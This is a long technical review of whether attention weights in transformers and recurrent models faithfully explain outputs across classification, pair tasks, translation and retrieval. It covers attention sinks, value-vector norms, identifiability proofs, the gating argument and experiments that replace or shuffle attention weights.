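# How well attention weights explain transformer outputs in classification, translation and retrieval

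## What attention weights are and what it means for them to explain an output

Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that a neural network uses to mix information from different parts of its input. They are central to the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Nearly all large language models now use this design. Each part of the input gets one weight and the weights add up to 1, so they can look like shares of importance. Researchers often draw them as heat maps over a text, and readers take the darkest words to be the ones that determined the model's output.

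Researchers have disputed that reading since 2019. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the dispute and identified a group of papers arguing that whether attention weights explain an output depends on the task. The weights may play quite different roles in a model that labels a film review as positive and in one that translates the review into German.

### How one attention head works

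A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through the network's layers in sequence, and each layer updates them. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called that position's hidden state.

An attention head is one of many small computations inside a layer. It multiplies each hidden state by three matrices learned in training and so gets three new vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head compares the query at *i* with the key at every available position *j*, turns the results into weights, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

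$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_n \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product of the query and key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Each vector has $d$ entries, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a range where training works well. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1.

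Suppose a model reads "great film", preceded by a marker that opens every input, and a head is updating the position of "film". Let the three scaled scores be 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With some made-up value vectors of two entries each, the sum comes out like this:

| Position | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Share of the output |
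|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 7% |
| "great" | 0.2 | (3, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 72% |
| "film" | 0.1 | (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 21% |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (0.77, 0.4) | 100% |

The opening marker has 70% of the weight but supplies 7% of the result, because its value vector is nearly zero. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) proposed the measure used in the last column. It takes the part of each weighted value vector that lies along the direction of the output and divides it by the output's length. A position's share is therefore its attention weight times the length of its value vector relative to the output's, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Unlike an attention weight, the share can be negative, which happens when the value vector points against the output.

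Real models resemble this toy case more for some tokens than for others. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once. For the marker that separates two passages, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that generates text. Attention weights alone accounted for about 8% of the variation in contribution at the first position and about 45% at later ones. The weights therefore carry some information about ordinary words, but leave more than half of the variation unexplained. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens in order of importance and measured how much worse the model performed, raw attention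 weights identified the important tokens less well than any of the three measures that also used the value vectors.

Tokens like the opening marker are called attention sinks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, define a sink as a token that receives very high attention while carrying little information. A common explanation is that the weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five open-weight models, the value vector at the sink is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one.

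Sinks do help the model, however. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse. Their explanation is that this vector points somewhat against the others and cancels the small, unwanted contributions that add up from many weakly attended words. Anyone who wants to use attention weights as importance scores therefore has to decide first how to handle sinks.

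### Which attention weights?

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from the output the model is generating, and the keys and values come from a separately encoded input. A translation model of the 2017 design applies self-attention to the source sentence in its encoder and to the translation so far in its decoder, and uses cross-attention to connect the two. Heat maps of cross-attention look the most like explanations, because when a model translates English into German, each new German word has its own set of weights over the English words.

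Most current chat models have no separate encoder. They place the instruction, any documents and the answer so far in one sequence and use self-attention throughout, with each position attending only to itself and earlier positions. Such a model can translate well without cross-attention. The kind of task therefore doesn't determine the kind of attention, although older experiments often varied the two together.

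A transformer has many heads. The 2017 translation model had six encoder layers and six decoder layers with eight heads in each attention block, which makes 144 heads, 48 of them for cross-attention. The standard small version of BERT also has 144, in 12 layers of 12. For a text of 100 tokens, each of BERT's heads produces a grid of 10,000 weights. Anyone who reports "the attention" on a word has therefore either chosen a head and a layer or averaged over many.

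The choice of layer can change which source word seems to explain the output. Kobayashi and colleagues give an example from a German-to-English system at the step where the decoder has just taken in "a" and is about to produce "student". Cross-attention concentrates on "ein" ("a") in the earlier layers and on "Schüler" ("student") in the later ones. Someone who looked only at an early layer would conclude that the model produced "student" because of "ein".

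Averaging avoids the arbitrary choice but mixes heads that do different jobs. Bastings and Filippova (2020) also point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a hidden state may already contain information from other positions, and averaging doesn't solve this problem. By the tenth layer, nine earlier layers have mixed the vector at the position of "film" with information from the words around it, so a high weight on that position doesn't necessarily mean that the word "film" mattered.

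A finding about attention weights in one architecture may not apply to another. Much of the early work on classification used recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, with a single attention computation on top, so researchers did not have to choose which head to examine. Some recent models have attention weights in only part of the network. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, which has three layers of Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention. Gated DeltaNet carries a running summary of the text forward, so those layers have no ordinary attention map to read.

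### The kinds of task

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) sorted tasks into three families in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, and most later discussion follows that division. One family is single-label classification, in which a model gives each text one label. In their example, their model had to classify a film review as positive or negative: "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." It gave the highest attention weights to "great", "too" and "bad", which include both positive and negative cues.

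A pair task has two input texts and one answer. The model might receive a question and a passage, or it might receive a premise such as "A man is playing a guitar" and a hypothesis such as "A man is making music" and have to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. In a generation task, such as translation from English to German, the model produces a sequence one token at a time and computes new attention weights at every step.

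A fourth case, looking up information in the input, has become important with long-context models. The standard test is the needle in a haystack. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes it, the experimenter inserts the answer to a question at a random place among many unrelated passages, and the model has to find and reproduce it. Lookup is a form of generation, but it deserves separate treatment because the experimenter knows in advance where the answer is and can check whether a head attends to it. Heads that attend to the answer while the model copies it are called retrieval heads.

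### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names the inputs that determined the output, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

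They also describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting never reflects how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Suppose a review classifier has learned to label anything with an exclamation mark as positive. A heat map that highlights only the exclamation mark would be faithful, but most people would take it for a bug.

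Asking people whether a heat map makes sense can therefore only measure plausibility. This is because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation of it is accurate would not need the explanation.

### Influence and support

When a model answers from documents, a similar distinction applies to whole passages. A passage influences a statement if removing it makes the model less likely to produce the statement. It supports the statement if its content backs it up. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call support "corroborative" and influence "contributive". They use the distinction to separate two research fields, one that generates citations and one that traces outputs to training data.

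Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, took the distinction over to the context a user supplies, and made influence measurable. For a response $R$, a context $C$, a query $Q$ and a passage $s$, one version of their measure is

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } s, Q).$$

The result is about 2.1 if removing the passage cuts the probability of the response from 0.8 to 0.1, and zero if the probability does not change. Two passages with the same fact can each score near zero, because when one is removed the model can still use the other.

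It is common for a cited document to support an answer that it did not influence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and has a document in its context that says "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. But the model also learned this fact in training, so it may have produced the answer from that parametric memory and attached the citation afterwards. The output text is the same either way. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this sense on questions based on Wikipedia.

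A passage can influence a statement without supporting it when the model misreads the passage. Suppose a passage says that a bridge closed in 1987, and the model writes that it opened in 1987. Removing the passage would probably remove the error, so the passage influenced the statement but doesn't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues see tracing such errors as a main use for measuring influence, since it leads directly to the sentence the model misread.

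Support is a relation between two texts, a passage and a statement, and a reader can check it without knowing who or what wrote the statement. Attention weights describe a computation inside one model. They could be evidence that a passage influenced what the model wrote, but they bear on support only indirectly, to the extent that the passages a model uses tend to back up what it writes.

### How to test the reading

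Ablation means removing or masking an input or a component of the model and measuring how the output changes. It comes closest to a direct test of influence, but a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data. Bastings and Filippova note that the model's output may change for that reason alone.

Saliency is an importance score for each input, computed from gradients or by perturbing the input. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input vector, but a model can be sensitive to a word that contributed little to a particular output. Multiplying the gradient by the input vector, $\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$, estimates the word's contribution. Unlike an attention weight, a saliency score covers the whole path from the input words to the output. Bastings and Filippova conclude that a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered has no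 good reason to use attention at all. Their argument is strong for that purpose, but it leaves open how often attention and saliency would agree.

Three other tests come up repeatedly:

- Replacing the weights: the experimenter swaps the model's attention weights for equal, random or shuffled ones and checks whether the output changes.
- Human annotation: people judge whether the words with the highest weights look relevant, or mark the relevant words themselves for comparison.
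- Switching off heads: the experimenter masks selected heads and compares the damage with that from masking others at random, as in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024).

These tests can give different results and all be correct. If the value vectors at all positions are nearly the same, shuffling the weights will hardly change the output, while deleting half the text might change it a great deal. Together, these results show that the output depended on the words but not on the weights.

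Vashishth and colleagues worked with the definition that "inputs with high attention weights are responsible for model output". A single counterexample is enough to show that this is false as a universal claim. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method of explanation to fail such a standard, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks. For attention, this means asking for which tasks a high weight on an input predicts that the output depended on that input. A fair comparison of tasks has to hold the architecture, the choice of heads and the test as constant as possible.

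## Theoretical reasons why the task could matter

Vashishth and colleagues made the best-known argument that the task matters. They proposed that attention in single-label classification works as a gate, which multiplies each part of a signal by a number between 0 and 1 to control how much of it passes through. They concluded that the weights in such a model do not reflect the reasons for its output, but that the weights in pair tasks and generation tasks can.

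### The gating argument

The argument concerns recurrent models with a single attention computation on top. The model scores the hidden state $h_i$ of each token and passes the weighted sum $h_\alpha$ to a classifier:

$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j \cdot c)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The vector $c$ serves as the query. The model learns $c$ during training, along with $W$ and $b$, and then uses the same $c$ for every text. The attention weights for a text therefore depend only on that text, which is the first premise.

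The second premise is that this computation has the form of a gate. A standard gate computes $f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$, where $X$ is the input, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\sigma$ maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. Attention is the case where $f$ leaves the hidden states unchanged, $g$ is the scoring function above and softmax replaces $\sigma$. An ordinary gate can give every word a weight near 1, whereas softmax weights must sum to 1, but this difference doesn't seem to affect the rest of the argument.

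The third premise is that the reduction fails for the other two families of task. In the pair-task model, the score for token $i$ of the first text is built from

$$u_i = \tanh(W_1 h_i^x + W_2 h^y),$$

where $h^y$ is the last hidden state of the second text. The same passage can therefore get different weights for different questions. In translation, the decoder's current state takes the place of $h^y$, so the weights change with every output word.

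In these equations, the pair-task classifier receives only the weighted sum over the first text, so the second text, such as a question, can reach it only through the weights. If an experimenter fixes the weights, the model has to answer without the question. Similarly, equal weights in the translation model would give the decoder the same average of the source sentence at every step. This design partly explains the large drops in performance that Vashishth and colleagues measured when they replaced the weights in these tasks. A model that also passed the question to the classifier by another route might lose much less.

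So the weights in these models are necessary for good output, but that doesn't mean the words with the highest weights determined a particular answer.

### Does a gate explain nothing?

The step from "it is a gate" to "it does not explain" is the weakest part of the argument, because a gate controls what gets through. If a gate passes three words of a review to the classifier and blocks the others completely, those three words are a faithful explanation, at least in the sense that the classifier had nothing else to use. Jain and Wallace (2019), who are among the main critics of reading ordinary attention weights as explanations, make this point in *Attention is not Explanation* about models with "hard" attention. These models select a subset of the input, and the selected words are responsible for the output "by construction".

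Vashishth and colleagues support their view with the film review quoted in the first section, where "great" and "bad" both got high weights. Because attention weights cannot be negative, they cannot show that one word counted for the label and the other against it. But a heat map that highlights both words could still be right about which words the classifier used.

One of Jain and Wallace's datasets also provides a direct counterexample. The model has to predict whether a hospital discharge summary carries the code for diabetes. This is single-label classification with a fixed query, so the attention is a gate in the sense of the proposition. Yet when the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed its output a great deal. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few tokens almost always indicate the disease, and that the prediction changes sharply when those tokens lose their weight.

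Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found the same effect, but stronger. Every change they made to the weights on this dataset reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to 0, meaning the model no longer correctly identified any diabetic patient. The summaries averaged 1,700 tokens, so equal weights would give a decisive token about 0.06% of the total.

### Redundant and concentrated evidence

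The diabetes summaries seem to differ from film reviews in how many positions carry the evidence. Tutek and Šnajder give a short derivation that makes this precise. Because the weights sum to 1, the classifier's score for a text is a weighted average of the scores it would give to each hidden state alone:

$$w \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_i \alpha_i (w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's parameters. Suppose that four hidden states score 2.0, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9 for "positive", and that the classifier gives that label when their attention-weighted average is above 0. The average always lies between 1.8 and 2.1, so the label is "positive" under any attention weights, and its probability stays between 86% and 89%.

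Now suppose only the first of four values carries the answer, so the scores are 5, 0, 0 and 0, and the model needs a weighted total above 2 to give that answer. A weight of 0.9 on the first value gives a total of 4.5. Equal weights give 1.25, so the model gets the answer wrong.

| Weights | Scores 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | Scores 5, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the first, the rest shared equally | 1.99 | 4.5 |
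| 0.25 on each | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 on the last, the rest shared equally | 1.91 | 0.17 |

In this calculation, whether the weights matter depends on how redundant the evidence is, not on the number of labels or input texts. The diabetes task is close to the right-hand column although it has one text and two labels. A question-answering task would be close to the left-hand column if every sentence of the passage repeated the answer.

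Trained models behave in much the same way. When Tutek and Šnajder ran single hidden states through the classifier of an ordinary recurrent model, most tokens in their example got nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. They then trained a second version with the same task, labels and form of gate, but added a penalty that kept each hidden state close to the vector of the word at its position. On IMDB film reviews, its F1 score was 87.1, against 88.3 for the ordinary model. Switching to equal weights lowered the second model's score by 56 points, compared with 10 for the ordinary model.

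Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* by measuring how alike the hidden states are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text, so it is 1 when they all point the same way. Ordinary recurrent models had values between 0.43 and 0.77. On the IMDB reviews, penalising conicity during training lowered it from 0.69 to 0.08, and accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs of the penalised models considerably, but hardly affected those of the ordinary models on several datasets.

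But conicity is only a rough guide. The ordinary model's conicity was higher on the diabetes summaries (0.61) than on Yelp reviews (0.53), even though the weights clearly matter for diabetes. Hidden states can point in roughly the same direction and still differ in the one respect the classifier uses.

The task may still matter indirectly, because it affects how a model stores information about its input. Tutek and Šnajder argue that training for a single label does not encourage a network to keep information about each word at that word's position. The network can discard irrelevant information and spread what it needs for the prediction across all the hidden states. A translation model has to produce a different word at each step, so its hidden states would probably remain more distinct.

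The effect of attention weights also depends on the architecture. In a preliminary experiment on the IMDB reviews, Tutek and Šnajder found that equal weights lowered the score by 10.0 points with one recurrent layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. The extra layers apparently gave the network more opportunity to spread the evidence around.

### Why the argument does not carry over to transformers

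The gating argument applies only when the query is fixed. In self-attention, each token has its own query, so the weight that "film" gives to "great" depends on both words and, after the first layer, on their context. Vashishth and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition does not hold for self-attention, and they found that shuffling a transformer's attention weights substantially reduced performance in classification as well.

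BERT is a partial exception in its first layer. Its classifier uses the final vector at the opening marker, which starts with the same vector for every text. The marker's query in that layer is therefore fixed, and each head acts as a gate when it updates the marker. From the second layer on, the marker's vector contains information from the text, so its queries vary with the text.

The contrast between single-label and pair tasks also largely disappears in BERT. It receives the two texts of a pair as one sequence with a separator between them, so it handles both kinds of task with the same computation. The question can reach the classifier through many heads and layers. Each layer also adds the output of attention to the vector already at a position, so changing the weights in one head doesn't cut off all the information from the question.

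For transformers, then, the equations give no reason to trust attention weights more in pair tasks than in single-label classification. A difference could still come from redundancy, for example if the model has to find a phone number that appears only once in a long document. This needs to be tested experimentally, because a transformer could copy the number to several positions before the final layers use it.

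### Large weights on short vectors

Some limits on reading attention weights hold in every task. One is that a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight, for ordinary tokens as well as markers such as BERT's separator. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each value vector after the head's output matrix had transformed it. In the BERT head where these lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with equal weights could differ thirteenfold in the size of their contributions.

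The variation is also systematic, as common words tended to have short vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of words like "the" mainly through the value vectors, which a map of the weights alone would not show. The same problem can arise in translation models, where the end-of-sentence token can have a large weight but a short vector.

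### Different weights, same output

Another limit is that a head's output may not determine its weights. If a head's value vectors have one entry each, with the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. The middle token would be the strongest on the first heat map and the weakest on the second, but the rest of the network would receive the same number.

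Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that different attention weights can generally produce the same weighted sum of value vectors when a text has more tokens than each value vector has entries. In BERT each value vector has 64 entries, so at most 64 of them can be linearly independent. In a longer text, some value vectors are linear combinations of others, so weight can shift among them without changing the sum. For a text of 128 tokens, the weights can change in at least 63 independent directions while still adding up to 1.

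Brunner and colleagues therefore split the weights into a part that cancels out and a part that affects the output, which they call effective attention. If $A$ is the matrix of weights and $T$ the matrix of transformed value vectors, then

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Proj}_{\text{LN}(T)}(A),$$

where $\text{LN}(T)$ is the set of all weight changes that $T$ maps to zero. In the example with the values 1, 2 and 3, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers no longer add up to 1, and in other cases some of them are negative. They also depend only on the head's output and its value vectors, so they carry no trace of which of the two sets of weights the head actually computed.

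The correction changes BERT's heat maps. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) compared raw and effective attention on five language tasks. The separator lost its prominence in four of them, and more of the weight went to nouns, verbs and pronouns. The opening marker kept its weight, although Kobayashi and colleagues had found that it contributes little. The two methods can disagree because effective attention removes only weight whose effect cancels out completely, so a token with a short vector can keep its weight while adding little to the output.

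Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof that attention weights are not unique considers only the second half of the computation. In the first half, a head computes its weights from products of queries and keys, and the dimension of the key vectors restricts which patterns are possible. Many of the alternative weights may therefore be impossible for the head to produce. They agree, however, that the weights can still be non-unique.

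Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, make a related objection to experiments that search for alternative weights separately for each text. Such a search doesn't show that any one trained model would produce all those weights. They also argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second set of weights doesn't refute the first. This seems right, but it makes the claim for attention much weaker. Someone who wants to know which words a decision depended on probably won't be satisfied with one of several incompatible answers.

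The proof depends on text length rather than on the task, but typical lengths differ between tasks. For heads with 64-entry value vectors, a 200-token film review is long enough for the proof to apply, but a 30-token sentence in a translation system is too short. A difference found between translation and review classification could therefore be due to text length rather than the task.

### Hidden states that mix several words

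The hidden state at a word's position also contains information from other words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each hidden state in BERT comes from the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at about 30% of positions.

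The position keeps some connection with the word. The texts had 58 tokens on average, so 10.7% is still about six times an equal share. Brunner and colleagues also recovered the original token from the last layer in 93% of cases with a simple learned transformation. A high weight on a position is therefore some, but not strong, evidence about the word there.

Recurrent encoders have the same problem, and Jain and Wallace suspect it is a main reason for their negative results. It also arises in translation, because the decoder attends to the source sentence only after the encoder has processed all of it. The exact shares in a translation encoder may differ from those in BERT.

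### Attention comes before the choice of word

A last limit, which Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) point out in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, is that a decoder computes its cross-attention before it selects the next word. Suppose a model is translating "Gestern kam Maria" and could begin with either "Yesterday" or "Maria". An explanation of the first choice should point to "Gestern", and an explanation of the second to "Maria". But the model computes one set of weights and uses them to calculate the probabilities of both words, so the weights are the same whichever word it produces.

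A gradient doesn't have this problem, because it is computed from the score of one particular word and so can differ between the two candidates. The problem is also less serious when only one continuation is likely, as when a model is halfway through copying a phone number. The problem also arises in classification, because the model computes its weights before it has a label, so the weights are the same for "positive" and "negative". That alone could explain high weights on both "great" and "bad", without invoking gates.

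Some methods produce weights that do depend on the chosen word. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, add an extra attention layer and adjust its weights by gradient descent until they favour a given target word. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, read the weights one step later, when the chosen word has become the decoder's input. They scored the results against word pairs that people had marked as translations of each other, and the error rate fell by 7.0 to 10.2 percentage points on three language pairs.

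Both methods are good at finding which source word a target word translates, but that is different from explaining why the model chose the target word. For example, after the model has written "Maria", the attention weights at the next step may point to the German word that "Maria" translates. Those weights can't have influenced the choice of "Maria", because the model computed them afterwards.

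## Experiments that replace the attention weights

In the first experiments that replaced trained models' attention weights, text classifiers often gave the same answer with very different weights. Models for question answering and translation were far more sensitive, which is the main experimental evidence that the task matters. But those models also differed from the classifiers in design, and replacing attention weights after training can harm a model's output for reasons that have little to do with whether the original weights explained it.

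### Early experiments on classification

Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks for seven single-label classification tasks, two kinds of question answering and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. After training, they shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times and took the median change in the output. They also used optimisation to find weights for each text that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering).

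In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, a model classifies a film review as negative with near certainty and gives a high weight to "waste" in "what a waste of time". The optimisation found other weights that concentrate on "was" and lead to the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so presenting a heat map of either set of weights as the explanation would be misleading. They found similar alternatives for many texts, including some in which the original model had put most of its weight on a single word. The diabetes summaries were the main exception.

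Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero instead of rearranging them, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They tested only classification, with five or ten possible labels per text. Their main model attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they altered the sentence weights. Zeroing the highest sentence weight changed the predicted label in only about 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. It usually had more effect than zeroing the weight of a randomly chosen sentence. Serrano and Smith suspect that several sentences in a text often each contain enough evidence for the right label.

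The next experiment removed items one at a time until the label changed. If attention weights ranked importance well, removing the highest-weighted items first should change the label quickly. This order did better than a random one, but ranking the items by gradient usually worked better still. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was.

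Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder, which can spread information across the whole text, with one that mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side. The label then changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, it changed even sooner, and attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. All these models used the same task, texts and form of attention, so much of the failure of attention weights in these classifiers seems to come from the recurrent encoder rather than from classification itself.

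### Alternative weights that a model can learn

One objection to these experiments is that the alternative weights come from the experimenter, not the model. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) argues that nobody would rely on weights the model does not produce, and that, with infinitely many alternatives, finding some that preserve the prediction is unsurprising. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the alternative weights might be very unlikely under their models.

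Wiegreffe and Pinter met this objection in *Attention is not not Explanation* by training a complete second model, which they called an adversary. Its training objective was to minimise

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. The first term measures how far apart the two models' predictions are, and the second how far apart their attention weights are. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the adversary towards more unusual weights. Unlike a separate search on each text, this procedure has to find one set of parameters that works for the whole dataset.

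"Attention is not not Explanation" includes two other tests. The first trained the same network with equal weights to see whether it needed learned weights. The second passed the learned weights to a much simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this model. The scores below are F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Adversary | Simple model with original weights | Simple model with adversary's weights |
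|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

On the two news datasets, equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets from the later tests, since a model that doesn't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything. On the other four, the adversaries predicted about as well as the original models with clearly different weights, which supports Jain and Wallace. But the adversaries' weights could not move as far from the originals as those found by the searches on single texts, so the weights are harder to change than those searches suggested. The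 exception was SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, where the weights could differ almost limitlessly without making the predictions worse.

The simple model did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. It usually did much worse with the adversaries' weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had pushed further from the originals for this test. The original weights therefore carry information about which words are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the original model relied on those words, since knowing which words are useful could help the simple model however the original model reached its answers.

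The results therefore varied between datasets even within single-label classification. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* that researchers should test attention separately for each task and dataset. Results also seemed to differ between kinds of task. Shuffling the attention weights had changed the answers of Jain and Wallace's model for questions about CNN news articles much more than it changed the outputs of most classifiers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and sentence pairs, but the method did not produce different weights. This is only weak evidence of a difference between tasks, because it comes from one failed attempt at training.

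### The same replacements on three kinds of task

Vashishth and colleagues systematically compared learned attention weights with equal weights, random weights and a shuffled version of the learned weights. Some models had equal weights throughout training and testing, while others learned their weights normally and got equal ones only in testing. The table gives their results for recurrent models with a standard form of attention. Classification and question-answering scores are percentages correct. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

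| Dataset | Kind of task | Normal score | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Single-label | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | Single-label | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | Single-label | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | Single-label | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | Pair | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
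| MultiNLI | Pair | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | Pair | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, easiest version | Pair | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k | Translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary | Translation | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Random weights gave almost the same results as equal ones. The contrast is striking: a classifier for film reviews loses less than one percentage point if it never learns any attention weights, while the SNLI model loses more than half its score. (Vashishth and colleagues put the average relative loss for single-label tasks at 0.1%, but the results in their own tables work out at about 0.6%.)

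Much of this contrast comes from the design of the pair-task models, in which the second text reaches the classifier only through the attention weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes the second text's influence. For example, the SNLI classifier receives the same average of "A man is playing a guitar" whether the second sentence is "A man is making music" or "A man is asleep".

The scores fit this account closely. With equal weights, the SNLI model gets 33.9% right. The largest of the three classes makes up 34.3% of the test set, so the model does no better than one that always gives the same answer. Vashishth and colleagues also tested a more elaborate pair model, and equal weights lowered its score from 78.1% to 33.9%. A model that receives only the first sentence cannot tell whether the second follows from it, so one would expect a fall to this level.

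The translation models allow a somewhat fairer comparison because their decoder keeps its own record of the translation so far, and equal weights still give it an average of the source sentence. On Multi30k, a set of image captions, the model with equal weights throughout reached 20.9 BLEU, two thirds of the normal score. Learned weights therefore helped much more in translation than in review classification, though the difference is smaller than the SNLI result would suggest.

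Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators to judge whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. They used 200 examples from IMDB and 200 from bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories with questions, and shuffled the weights in half the examples. With the original weights, the annotators found the top three words relevant in 84% of the IMDB examples and 98.5% of the bAbI ones. Shuffling made most of the top words irrelevant in both datasets, but accuracy fell only from 91% to about 84% on IMDB, compared with a fall from 98% to 24% on bAbI.

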